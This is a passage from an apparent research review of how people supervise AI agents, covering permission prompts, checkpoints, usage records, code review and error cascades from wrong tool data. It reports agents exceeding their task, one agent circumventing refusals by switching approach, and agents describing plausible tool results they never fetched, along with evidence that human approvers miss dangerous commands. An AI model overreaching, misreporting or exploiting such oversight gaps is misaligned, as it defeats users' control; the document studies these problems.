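| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimated the gap between them and the people asked to approve each action at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the group that had the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the required actions through, so no group blocked overreach simply by refusing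 everything.

The rules failed mainly because they usually left the decision to participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133 of them.

Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never". Another 23 chose "ask", and they then approved 65% of the requests to read their bank transactions and 74% of the requests to read their private messages.

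It isn't clear why people approved more after writing rules. Those most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and so not seen a prompt for it, leaving more willing people to answer. But this can't fully explain the difference, because even if the 31 automatic blocks are counted as refusals, participants approved 58% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action.

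Some participants also approved actions they had earlier said they would never allow. Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted an assistant to handle various actions. In 56 cases, someone said "never" to an action but later set an "ask" rule that covered it. When prompted, they approved the action in 24 of those cases. People seem to find it harder to refuse a specific, apparently useful request than to reject the same action in the abstract.

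Participants in all three groups reported feeling a similarly high degree of control, so a feeling of control isn't a good measure of protection. A company that surveyed its users would not have learned that one group was letting through one and a half times as much overreach as another.

The other two groups' results help test whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. People who used the automated reviewer saw ten prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight, but they still approved slightly more of the overreach. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and much of what the automated reviewer escalated was overreach, which may take longer to judge than a routine calendar entry.

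Yan's participants had nothing at risk, and approving overreach isn't always a mistake. In the group that had to approve everything, 88% agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Yan also recruited additional people only for the group with rules, after the first round produced just 16 usable participants there. An analysis limited to the first round found an even larger gap of 25 points.

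### Checking partway through a task

A system could choose when a person checks the agent's work, instead of asking about categories of action. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking a trip or filling in a spreadsheet. When the final result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning and inspected each step until they found the first error. They then explained the correction to the agent and waited while it redid everything from that step onward.

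Zhou and colleagues turned this behavior into a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the total time. From the last step that the user has confirmed, the expected time with a given next checkpoint is:

expected time = time to confirm + (chance of no error × time for the rest of the task) + the sum, over every step where the first error might occur, of chance × (time to find it + time to explain the correction + time to redo the work + time for the rest of the task)

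If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance that its first error comes at step m is p^(m − 1) × (1 − p). The model works backward from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and for each step finds the next checkpoint that gives the lowest expected time. The probability and the times can differ from step to step, so the model puts more checks where errors are likely or the work takes long to redo.

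In one task in their main experiment, a simulated shopping agent took eight steps of 20 seconds each and got each step right 87.5% of the time, so it had a 34% chance of finishing without an error. If it makes its first error at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds.

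Redoing work takes about 68 seconds with one check at the end and 44 seconds with an extra check halfway, averaged over all the places where the first error could occur and assuming that the agent gets every repeated step right. The extra check therefore saves time if it takes the user less than 24 seconds. She could spend a little longer on it and still save time, because she would also have fewer steps to search for the error.

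Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Tasks took an average of 228.86 seconds with the checkpoints, 13.54% less than the 264.70 seconds with a single check. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that the interruptions disrupted their work.

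The time saved depended on when the agent made its error. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. Each confirmation took 38% less time than a check at the end, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

These results concern time, and the model is less suited to preventing harm because it assumes that a user who checks a wrong result always recognizes it. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 tasks, in some cases because the agent's choice, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, wasn't obviously a mistake. If users approved most errors, as Anthropic's testers did, checkpoints would mark bad work as correct, and later searches for the mistake would start after the step where it occurred.

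Participants also had good reason to be alert, because six of their seven tasks contained an error. The model counts only time, so it treats a wrong payment as if the agent could simply redo it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for other consequences and require checks before high-stakes actions, no matter how reliable the agent seems. They simulated other schedules but did not test them on people, so the experiment does not show how much slower confirming every step would have been.

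### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are website designs that steer visitors into choices against their own interests, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each and recruited 22 people. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser-using agent, on the other eight.

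The supervisors watched recordings of Operator. They could pause a recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip the rest if they disagreed. For each design, Tang and colleagues compared the ten to twelve people who encountered it alone with the ten to twelve who encountered it as supervisors.

Supervised runs avoided ten of the 16 designs more often than people did alone, four equally often and two less often. The average avoidance rate was 72% for people alone and 85% for supervised runs. Tang and colleagues credit human oversight, but much of the improvement may come from Operator. When they tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user at the other five, so a supervisor could avoid those 11 by letting the recording play.

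The five designs at which Operator stopped are a better test of the supervisors.

| Design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected by default | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced sharing of information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised or hidden | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

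Across these five, the average rose from 33% to 54%. With so few people per design, one person changes a rate by eight to ten percentage points, so the individual rows are only rough guides. For example, the rate for registration fell from four people out of ten to three out of twelve. Still, people seem to do better when an agent stops at the point where the choice matters than when they come across the choice in the middle of a task.

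Part of the gain came from caution, because participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Tang and colleagues counted this as avoiding the design. The purchases were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by abandoning them. A manager who stopped her shop's agent at every surprise would avoid many traps, but her shop would run out of supplies such as coffee.

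Supervisors also saw less of the website. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative after 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." If the shop's manager did the same, she would judge whether $900 is a fair price for 200 bags without noticing that another supplier on the same page charges $700.

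The screen made this worse. It showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the screen didn't show its reasons. More detail would not necessarily have helped, since they were already struggling to follow what they had.

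### Fewer, earlier or better requests

The experiments offer little evidence that people review ten requests better than 18. Yan's participants did not refuse more overreach when an automated reviewer cut their prompts from 18 to ten. The decline after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment suggests that the number matters more in long sessions, but even the freshest testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. Cutting the number of prompts saves time, but people may not use that time to read the remaining ones.

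Changing the timing of requests has worked better, at least for efficiency. In Zhou and colleagues' study, early checkpoints saved participants from waiting while an agent redid long stretches of work. Deciding in advance also worked when people made a final decision. Yan's "never" rules stopped every action they covered without needing anyone's attention. Interfaces might therefore work better if they offered narrower rules that people are willing to make final, such as "never read my messages" or "allow payments under $20 to this supplier". Yan proposes such rules but did not test them.

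Displaying the word "Verify" on a screen did not help Skitka's students, but explaining the errors they were likely to make reduced one of the two kinds. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, shorter stretches of work were quicker to check. None of these experiments varied the evidence in the request. A prompt could show the manager a stock count from a second source beside the agent's figure, which might help her catch an order based on a wrong record.

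Another difference between the experiments may matter more than any of these changes, namely how often people had something to reject.

| Experiment | What people should have rejected | How often it came up | Share they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approving every action of a simulated assistant | Actions beyond the task | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Students with a cockpit aid | Wrong instructions | 6 of 100 events | 35% |
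| Testers of a coding agent | A dangerous command | Once per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 14% |

People rejected a smaller share of bad actions as those actions became rarer. The three groups also differed in their tasks, their training and what they stood to lose, so the table doesn't show that rarity was the cause. If it was, real supervisors could catch a smaller share than people did in any of these experiments, because an agent at work may propose something dangerous far less often than once in 50 actions. A researcher could settle this by varying the rate of bad actions within a single experiment, which none of these did.

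All of the agent experiments used a single session per person and tasks that were not the participants' own. They therefore didn't measure how supervision changes over weeks, as a supervisor might learn an agent's habits or stop looking at its requests altogether. No participant supervised several agents at once. Cummings and Mitchell's operators handled four drones, but a drone sends simpler requests than an agent that writes code.

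The most important gap is therefore the ordinary case of an expert who supervises many agents in her own work, where she knows the material and her mistakes have real consequences. Her knowledge might make her much better than Anthropic's testers at spotting dangerous requests, or long experience of harmless ones might make her worse. Anthropic's method could test this fairly safely. It changes only the text of a prompt, so an employer could occasionally show its engineers a dangerous command with no risk that the command would run.

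## What usage records and interviews show about supervision in practice

Companies that sell agents keep records of how people supervise agents in their own work, which the experiments did not cover. The records describe millions of real tasks, but users choose their own tasks and settings, so a difference between two groups of users may come mostly from those choices rather than from how they supervise.

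### How long agents run and who stops them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. It measures the length of each turn, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because a doubling of the user base brought in different kinds of work, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks.

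The user can look at the result of a typical turn within a minute. In a 45-minute turn, an agent that acts every two seconds completes 1,350 actions. But turn length is only a rough guide to how much there is to supervise, because a faster model does the same work in less time and several agents can work in parallel within one turn.

As users gained experience, they used full auto-approval, in which the agent never waits for permission, more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

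The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval before acting in 11%. These stops involve a person without a prompt for every action. However, they depend on the agent recognizing that it is unsure, so it has no reason to ask if it misreads 12 cases of coffee as 12 bags without noticing.

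### A change of method or a loss of control

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, as assessed by a model, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

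The same figures could also reflect weaker supervision. An interruption rate does not measure how often people should have stepped in. If experienced users attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges they may, the agent will need more correction, and interruptions could rise even if people watch less closely. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users most often stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

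The two trends may come from different users. Some might approve everything and walk away, while others watch closely and interrupt often. The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures on experience cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start.

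To choose between these interpretations, a researcher would need to know what share of the agent's mistakes people caught under each method, and how quickly.

### What approval rates can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. The company argues that the low rejection rate for prompts suggests that many people approve them by reflex.

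The approval rate alone can't establish that users are inattentive. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts and refuses 30. If five of the 1,000 were dangerous, her refusals could include all five or none of them, and a perfect reviewer would have approved 995 prompts, more than her 970. Her approval rate would show that she missed a dangerous prompt only if more than 30 were dangerous. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence of inattention, because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous.

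The comparison with plans is also less clear than it looks, because a plan contains more to object to than a single action. If a plan had 16 steps and users independently objected to each one 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans without being any more careful. People may also reject a plan to improve it, as the shop's manager might if she wanted tea added to the order. Still, users could hardly reject so many plans for these reasons without reading them, so a plan may be a better place to ask for a person's judgment.

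Many users have also arranged to see fewer permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent because such a program can do almost anything. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

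The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users have left on. A user who tires of prompts and turns them all off no longer affects the rate, even though she has stopped reviewing actions altogether.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and under auto mode, in which a separate model reviews each action. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose account holders had agreed to let the company analyze their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10; deleting rows from a live company database, for example, scored 7. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

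Harm that rated 7 or above in severity and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. This fits the result of Anthropic's experiment with testers, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

Users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or better backups. Under manual approval, a user's standing rules still let commands run without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets the broadest rules aside. A person may therefore never have reviewed some of the harmful actions in the manual group. If so, the comparison is partly evidence against broad standing permissions rather than against human review.

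The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they may not show how common harm was in each mode. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and ten in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common. This could happen if the systems often flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked something alarming. Anthropic gives no session counts that would rule this out.

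The grading adds uncertainty because a model can misjudge what a user wanted. The grading model might also overlook the same kinds of harm as the model that reviews actions in auto mode, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. Human graders who didn't know which mode was used could check a sample, and randomly assigning users to modes would deal with most of the other problems.

### Reviewing the work afterward

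A person who lets an agent run freely can still check its work before anyone uses it. Software companies have a routine for this, in which a developer submits a proposed change (a pull request) and a colleague normally reviews it before it is merged into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's labels.

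Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early 2025 level. AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated the gain from adopting and using AI at about 1.46 times. The reviewers' workload depended on the total increase, whatever its cause. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

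| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Typical size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

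The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also tripled, so about nine times as many went without human review. By the same arithmetic, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of reviewers had grown by half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

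This resembles the behavior of the congested reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. But an approval without comment isn't always careless, since a good change may need no comment. Company policy also caused some of the shift, because late in the study the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures depend on someone noticing a fault. If fewer people read the code, faults may take longer to find, which could keep the number of reversals low for a while. He and colleagues therefore do not rule out hidden defects or code that is harder to maintain.

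The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, which made large gains easier. Other companies may therefore see smaller increases in output and less pressure on reviewers. The company's experience still weakens the case for relying on a final check, because developers who stop approving individual actions leave more for the final reviewer to catch, and reviewers at this company already had twice as much to review.

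### How developers explain their decisions

Usage records show what people click but not why. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions.

About 48% of those 107 said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default. Respondents could choose several answers, and many apparently vary their habits. 77% check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Such selective attention could be a sensible use of limited time, but it works poorly when a dangerous request looks routine.

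A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the requests had come to look alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast agent. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would test whether the code ran but not read it. Fatigue, familiarity and deadlines are therefore all among the reasons people approve requests without reading them. Salerno and colleagues warn that software should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants, because it might learn to approve whatever she was too busy to read.

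The survey supports both readings of Anthropic's usage data. 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52% check the result at the end. But 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 42% sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The same person may do all of these on different days. Respondents most often linked closer supervision to important or risky work (70%), while 32% relaxed their supervision after an agent had proved reliable.

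About 62% of respondents also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrative control of a computer. However, Yan's participants did not always keep to such limits when a prompt appeared.

Refusing an agent's request doesn't always resolve the user's concern. After one interviewee refused several requests while debugging, the agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a manager who refuses a coffee order from one supplier may want no coffee at all.

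The volunteers came largely from professional contacts and online communities. Their answers are self-reported, so they may overestimate how careful they are. In a separate question, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, compared with the 48% who said they read the requests carefully.

### Agents outside coding

The evidence from coding may not apply in fields where errors take longer to discover. Anthropic's February study also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. Nearly half were for software engineering, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

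A model classified each call from its context, rating 73% as having a human in the loop in some form and only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, as irreversible. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, where the work was harder to follow.

Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits, because the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. However, the figures may miss reviews that customers do later, where Anthropic can't see them. The sample also mixes real work with tests. It doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed an action, so a person who approved a refund in two seconds would count as a human in the loop.

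### Whether supervisors lose the skill they need

Medicine offers independent evidence on the narrower question of whether routine use of AI makes people worse at a task when they have to do it alone. Bainbridge predicted that people who supervise automated plants would lose skill in this way. During a colonoscopy, doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as they work.

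A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The researchers told The Hospitalist that every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result.

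The study was retrospective and had no randomized comparison group, so other changes during the same period could have contributed to the drop. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no comparable loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

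| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The less experienced doctors also had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with it, though the study was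 retrospective and included only six people.

The Polish and Norwegian studies may both be right, because they tested doctors at different times. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors on unassisted colonoscopies during a period when they used AI for other colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI was gone, and suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish conditions are closer to those of a person supervising an agent, who has to catch its mistakes while still relying on it every day. A skill that returned only after a few months without the agent would return too late to help with this.

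The comparison with agents is also loose because an agent's supervisor may get less practice than a doctor who uses AI. The doctor still performs the whole examination and only gets help spotting growths, whereas an agent may do an entire task while its supervisor does something else. The supervisor's skills could therefore fade faster. A company could test this by planting known faults in code and measuring how many its developers find without AI, before they start using agents and at intervals afterward.

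## How flawed data become actions: mechanisms and tests of agents

A supervisor whose skills are intact can still approve a harmful action if the data she sees are wrong. For example, buying 1,188 bags of coffee makes sense if the warehouse is nearly empty but is an expensive mistake if it is full, and the permission prompt looks the same either way.

### One wrong stock count, step by step

Suppose the chain's warehouse holds 1,200 bags of coffee, and the manager has told the agent to keep it at that level. Overnight, a software fault changes the stock record from 1,200 to 12. The error can then spread in six steps:

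1. The agent reads the record. The system returns 12 in the usual format, with no error message.
2. The agent treats the number as fact. It writes "12 bags in stock" in its notes, without adding that the figure came from a single unchecked record.
3. The agent makes a plan. It subtracts 12 from 1,200 and decides to order 1,188 bags.
4. The agent acts. The order is large enough to need approval, so the manager opens the stock record, sees 12 and approves. The supplier ships the coffee.
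5. The agent saves what it did. It adds the purchase to a shared order history, with a note that coffee had almost run out.
6. Another agent reads the history. This agent forecasts demand. It finds the large order and the note, concludes that coffee is selling fast and raises the target to 2,000 bags.

When the coffee arrives, the stock system adds 1,188 to 12 and shows 1,200 bags, but the warehouse holds 2,388. The mistake is now harder to see than before the order because the record looks normal. With its new target of 2,000, the ordering agent then buys another 800 bags. If someone counted the shelves and corrected the stock record, the forecast would still be wrong because it relies on the order history and the note.

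In such a chain, which researchers call a cascade, later steps or other systems take one error as fact and make further errors. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three ways this happens among agents: one agent uses another's output as a premise, several agents repeat a claim until it seems confirmed, or an agent stores an unverified claim that others reuse. The coffee forecast went wrong in the first and third ways.

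The first step can fail even if no software is faulty. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that an agent's view of a computer system may be delayed or outdated, because the system keeps changing while the agent works. The software that connects the agent to the stock database may also return only part of a record, even when the database is correct. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) therefore argues that investigators should examine the whole path from the data source to the agent.

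### Why approval fails when everyone reads the same record

The manager's check failed because she used the same record as the agent. Yesterday's count would have exposed the mistake, since the chain doesn't sell 1,188 bags overnight. A reviewer can catch a data error only with information that the error has not affected.

An approver can check the record against a separate source, such as yesterday's count, the sales figures, or her memory of a full warehouse on Monday. A second approver who opened the same record would add nothing. Yesterday's count would not reveal the error if the record had been wrong for a week. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if she has an independent view of what is happening in it.

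The same is true when an agent checks its own data. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which introduces a test of agents that analyze data, warns against counting extra tool calls as evidence of a proper check. The agent may have repeated the same calculation, looked at irrelevant rows or returned to the same unreliable source.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows how badly reviewers can judge agents without the right data. Three people judged whether agents had completed 100 tasks correctly. They saw a description of each task, but not the data that the agent's simulated tools should have returned. All three agreed on 91 of the tasks.

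Gurram then wrote a program that worked out the correct data for 85 of those tasks. The program disagreed with the majority of the reviewers on 18. Gurram checked these cases against the correct data and found that the program was right in 16 and the reviewers in none, while two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had used no tool but described a plausible result. The reviewers' close agreement was therefore poor evidence that they were right, because they all lacked the same information.

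AI reviewers had the same weakness. In his main experiment, Gurram changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, such as the city in a request for weather data. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, this raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three AI models judged the same answers without the correct data and found an increase of only 2.5 percentage points. The agents used older models, and more than half of their answers were wrong even without the change, so the error rates themselves are weak evidence about current agents.

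### How errors add up over many steps

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still be likely to make at least one during a long task. If each of n steps has the same chance p of an error, and errors are independent, the formula is:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An agent that acts every two seconds completes 100 steps in a little over three minutes.

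| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

The formula is misleading when errors share a cause. Suppose all 100 steps use one stock record, which is wrong on 1% of days. Only 1% of runs then contain any errors, but each of those runs contains 100. The average is still one error per run, as with independent errors, but the manager would face rare, large failures instead of frequent small ones. The 63% figure would overstate how often runs contain errors and would not show how many errors each of those runs contains.

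It also overstates the danger if the agent or a separate check corrects errors before they matter. If half were corrected immediately, the chance of an uncorrected error would be 0.5% per step, and the chance of at least one in 100 steps would fall to 39%. Reid and colleagues expect compounding to be worst in long-term planning, where nobody has a correct plan to compare with the agent's.

Some errors are harmless. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had an AI model judge whether each of 167 wrong values in online-shopping tasks would change the final result. It judged that 146 (87%) would. In a typical harmless case, the agent received an average viewing time of 77 seconds instead of 64, but both were above the 60-second threshold that mattered. Zhang and colleagues chose values that later steps relied on, so a larger share of everyday errors is probably harmless.

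The formula gives the chance of an error, but not how far the error spreads. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses a ratio to measure this in a chain of agents that each revise earlier agents' work. The ratio is below one if errors shrink along the chain, about one if they persist and above one if they grow. All three can happen because a later agent may correct an earlier mistake or build on it.

### How often agents notice a wrong value

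In tests, an agent "notices" an error if what it writes or does next treats the error as a problem. The tests show that whether agents notice depends heavily on whether a tool reports an error or returns a believable wrong answer.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In most trials, one tool failed once. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, and in 58.8% of cases when it returned a plausible wrong value.

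Even 58.8% overstates how well the agents detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly. The wrong value therefore accounts for only about 32 of the 58.8 percentage points. The 58.8% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.7% to 71.2%.

Zhang and colleagues found lower rates in tasks based on real business data. They used nine processes already running on a company's internal platform, for jobs such as recommending products. Ten models each continued partly finished tasks from the same points. The record of earlier steps contained a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit error.

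| What the agent received | Noticed a problem | Completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | Not applicable | 72–83% |
| Explicit error | 47–59% | 51–56% |
| Plausible wrong value | 21–34% | 28–40% |

The ranges cover the ten models. The models' noticing rates are lower than those Kraishan reported, partly because Zhang and colleagues defined noticing more strictly, requiring an agent to identify the problem and act on it.

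The agents did better when a tool returned an explicit error and no value than when it returned a wrong value. The error gave them a reason to look for the information again. In this test, repeating the request to the original tool would have returned the right answer, whereas the stock system in the coffee example would return 12 every time.

Errors early in a task did the most damage. Agents correctly completed 31% of tasks with early errors, compared with 40% when the error came late, even though they noticed a larger share of early errors (26%) than of later ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong value is easier to spot in a short record but has more later steps to affect. Only 13 of the 167 errors came late, so the comparison is rough.

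Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before answering with similar, more direct models from the same companies. The reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they were no more likely to reach the right end state. Three pairs are too few to support a general rule, and only one pair showed a clear difference by itself.

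### When agents use answers they could have corrected

An agent can learn how much coffee is in a warehouse only by reading a record. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested cases where, by contrast, a model could have answered correctly without help. They gave 14 models false results from a web search, a second AI agent that summarized documents, and a program that did arithmetic, then counted how often the false content appeared in the final answer.

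| Source of the false result | Used in the final answer | Used when the model could answer correctly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summary by another agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic program | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These figures are for believable errors, but the models also accepted some obvious ones. They used 24.5% of the arithmetic program's results that were wrong by a factor of between about two and 100. The stock record was wrong by a factor of 100. An agent that reads a stock count is less able to catch such an error than these models were, because it cannot work out the correct number itself.

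More advanced models did somewhat better in the search test. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 used about half of the false results, and 33% to 40% when they had answered correctly without a search.

Using a search result instead of what a model learned in training is often right, since the world may have changed. An agent that rejected every surprising stock count would also miss real shortages. The arithmetic results are harder to excuse. In a smaller comparison, six models used 40.2% of the wrong numbers when the program supplied them, but only 1.8% of the same numbers when the user did. The two versions of the test also differed in whether the model could use tools, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap.

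### Outdated, missing and contradictory data

Many of the false search results in Yang and colleagues' test contained outdated facts, such as the name of a former German chancellor. Models used false results more often for facts that change quickly, which are also the facts an agent most needs to search for.

Zhang and colleagues defined outdated values as a type of error but left them out of their test. An outdated value can look normal, and the agent could recognize one only with earlier or dated evidence, which it didn't have. Similarly, a manager who sees last night's stock count without a date can't tell that it is old.

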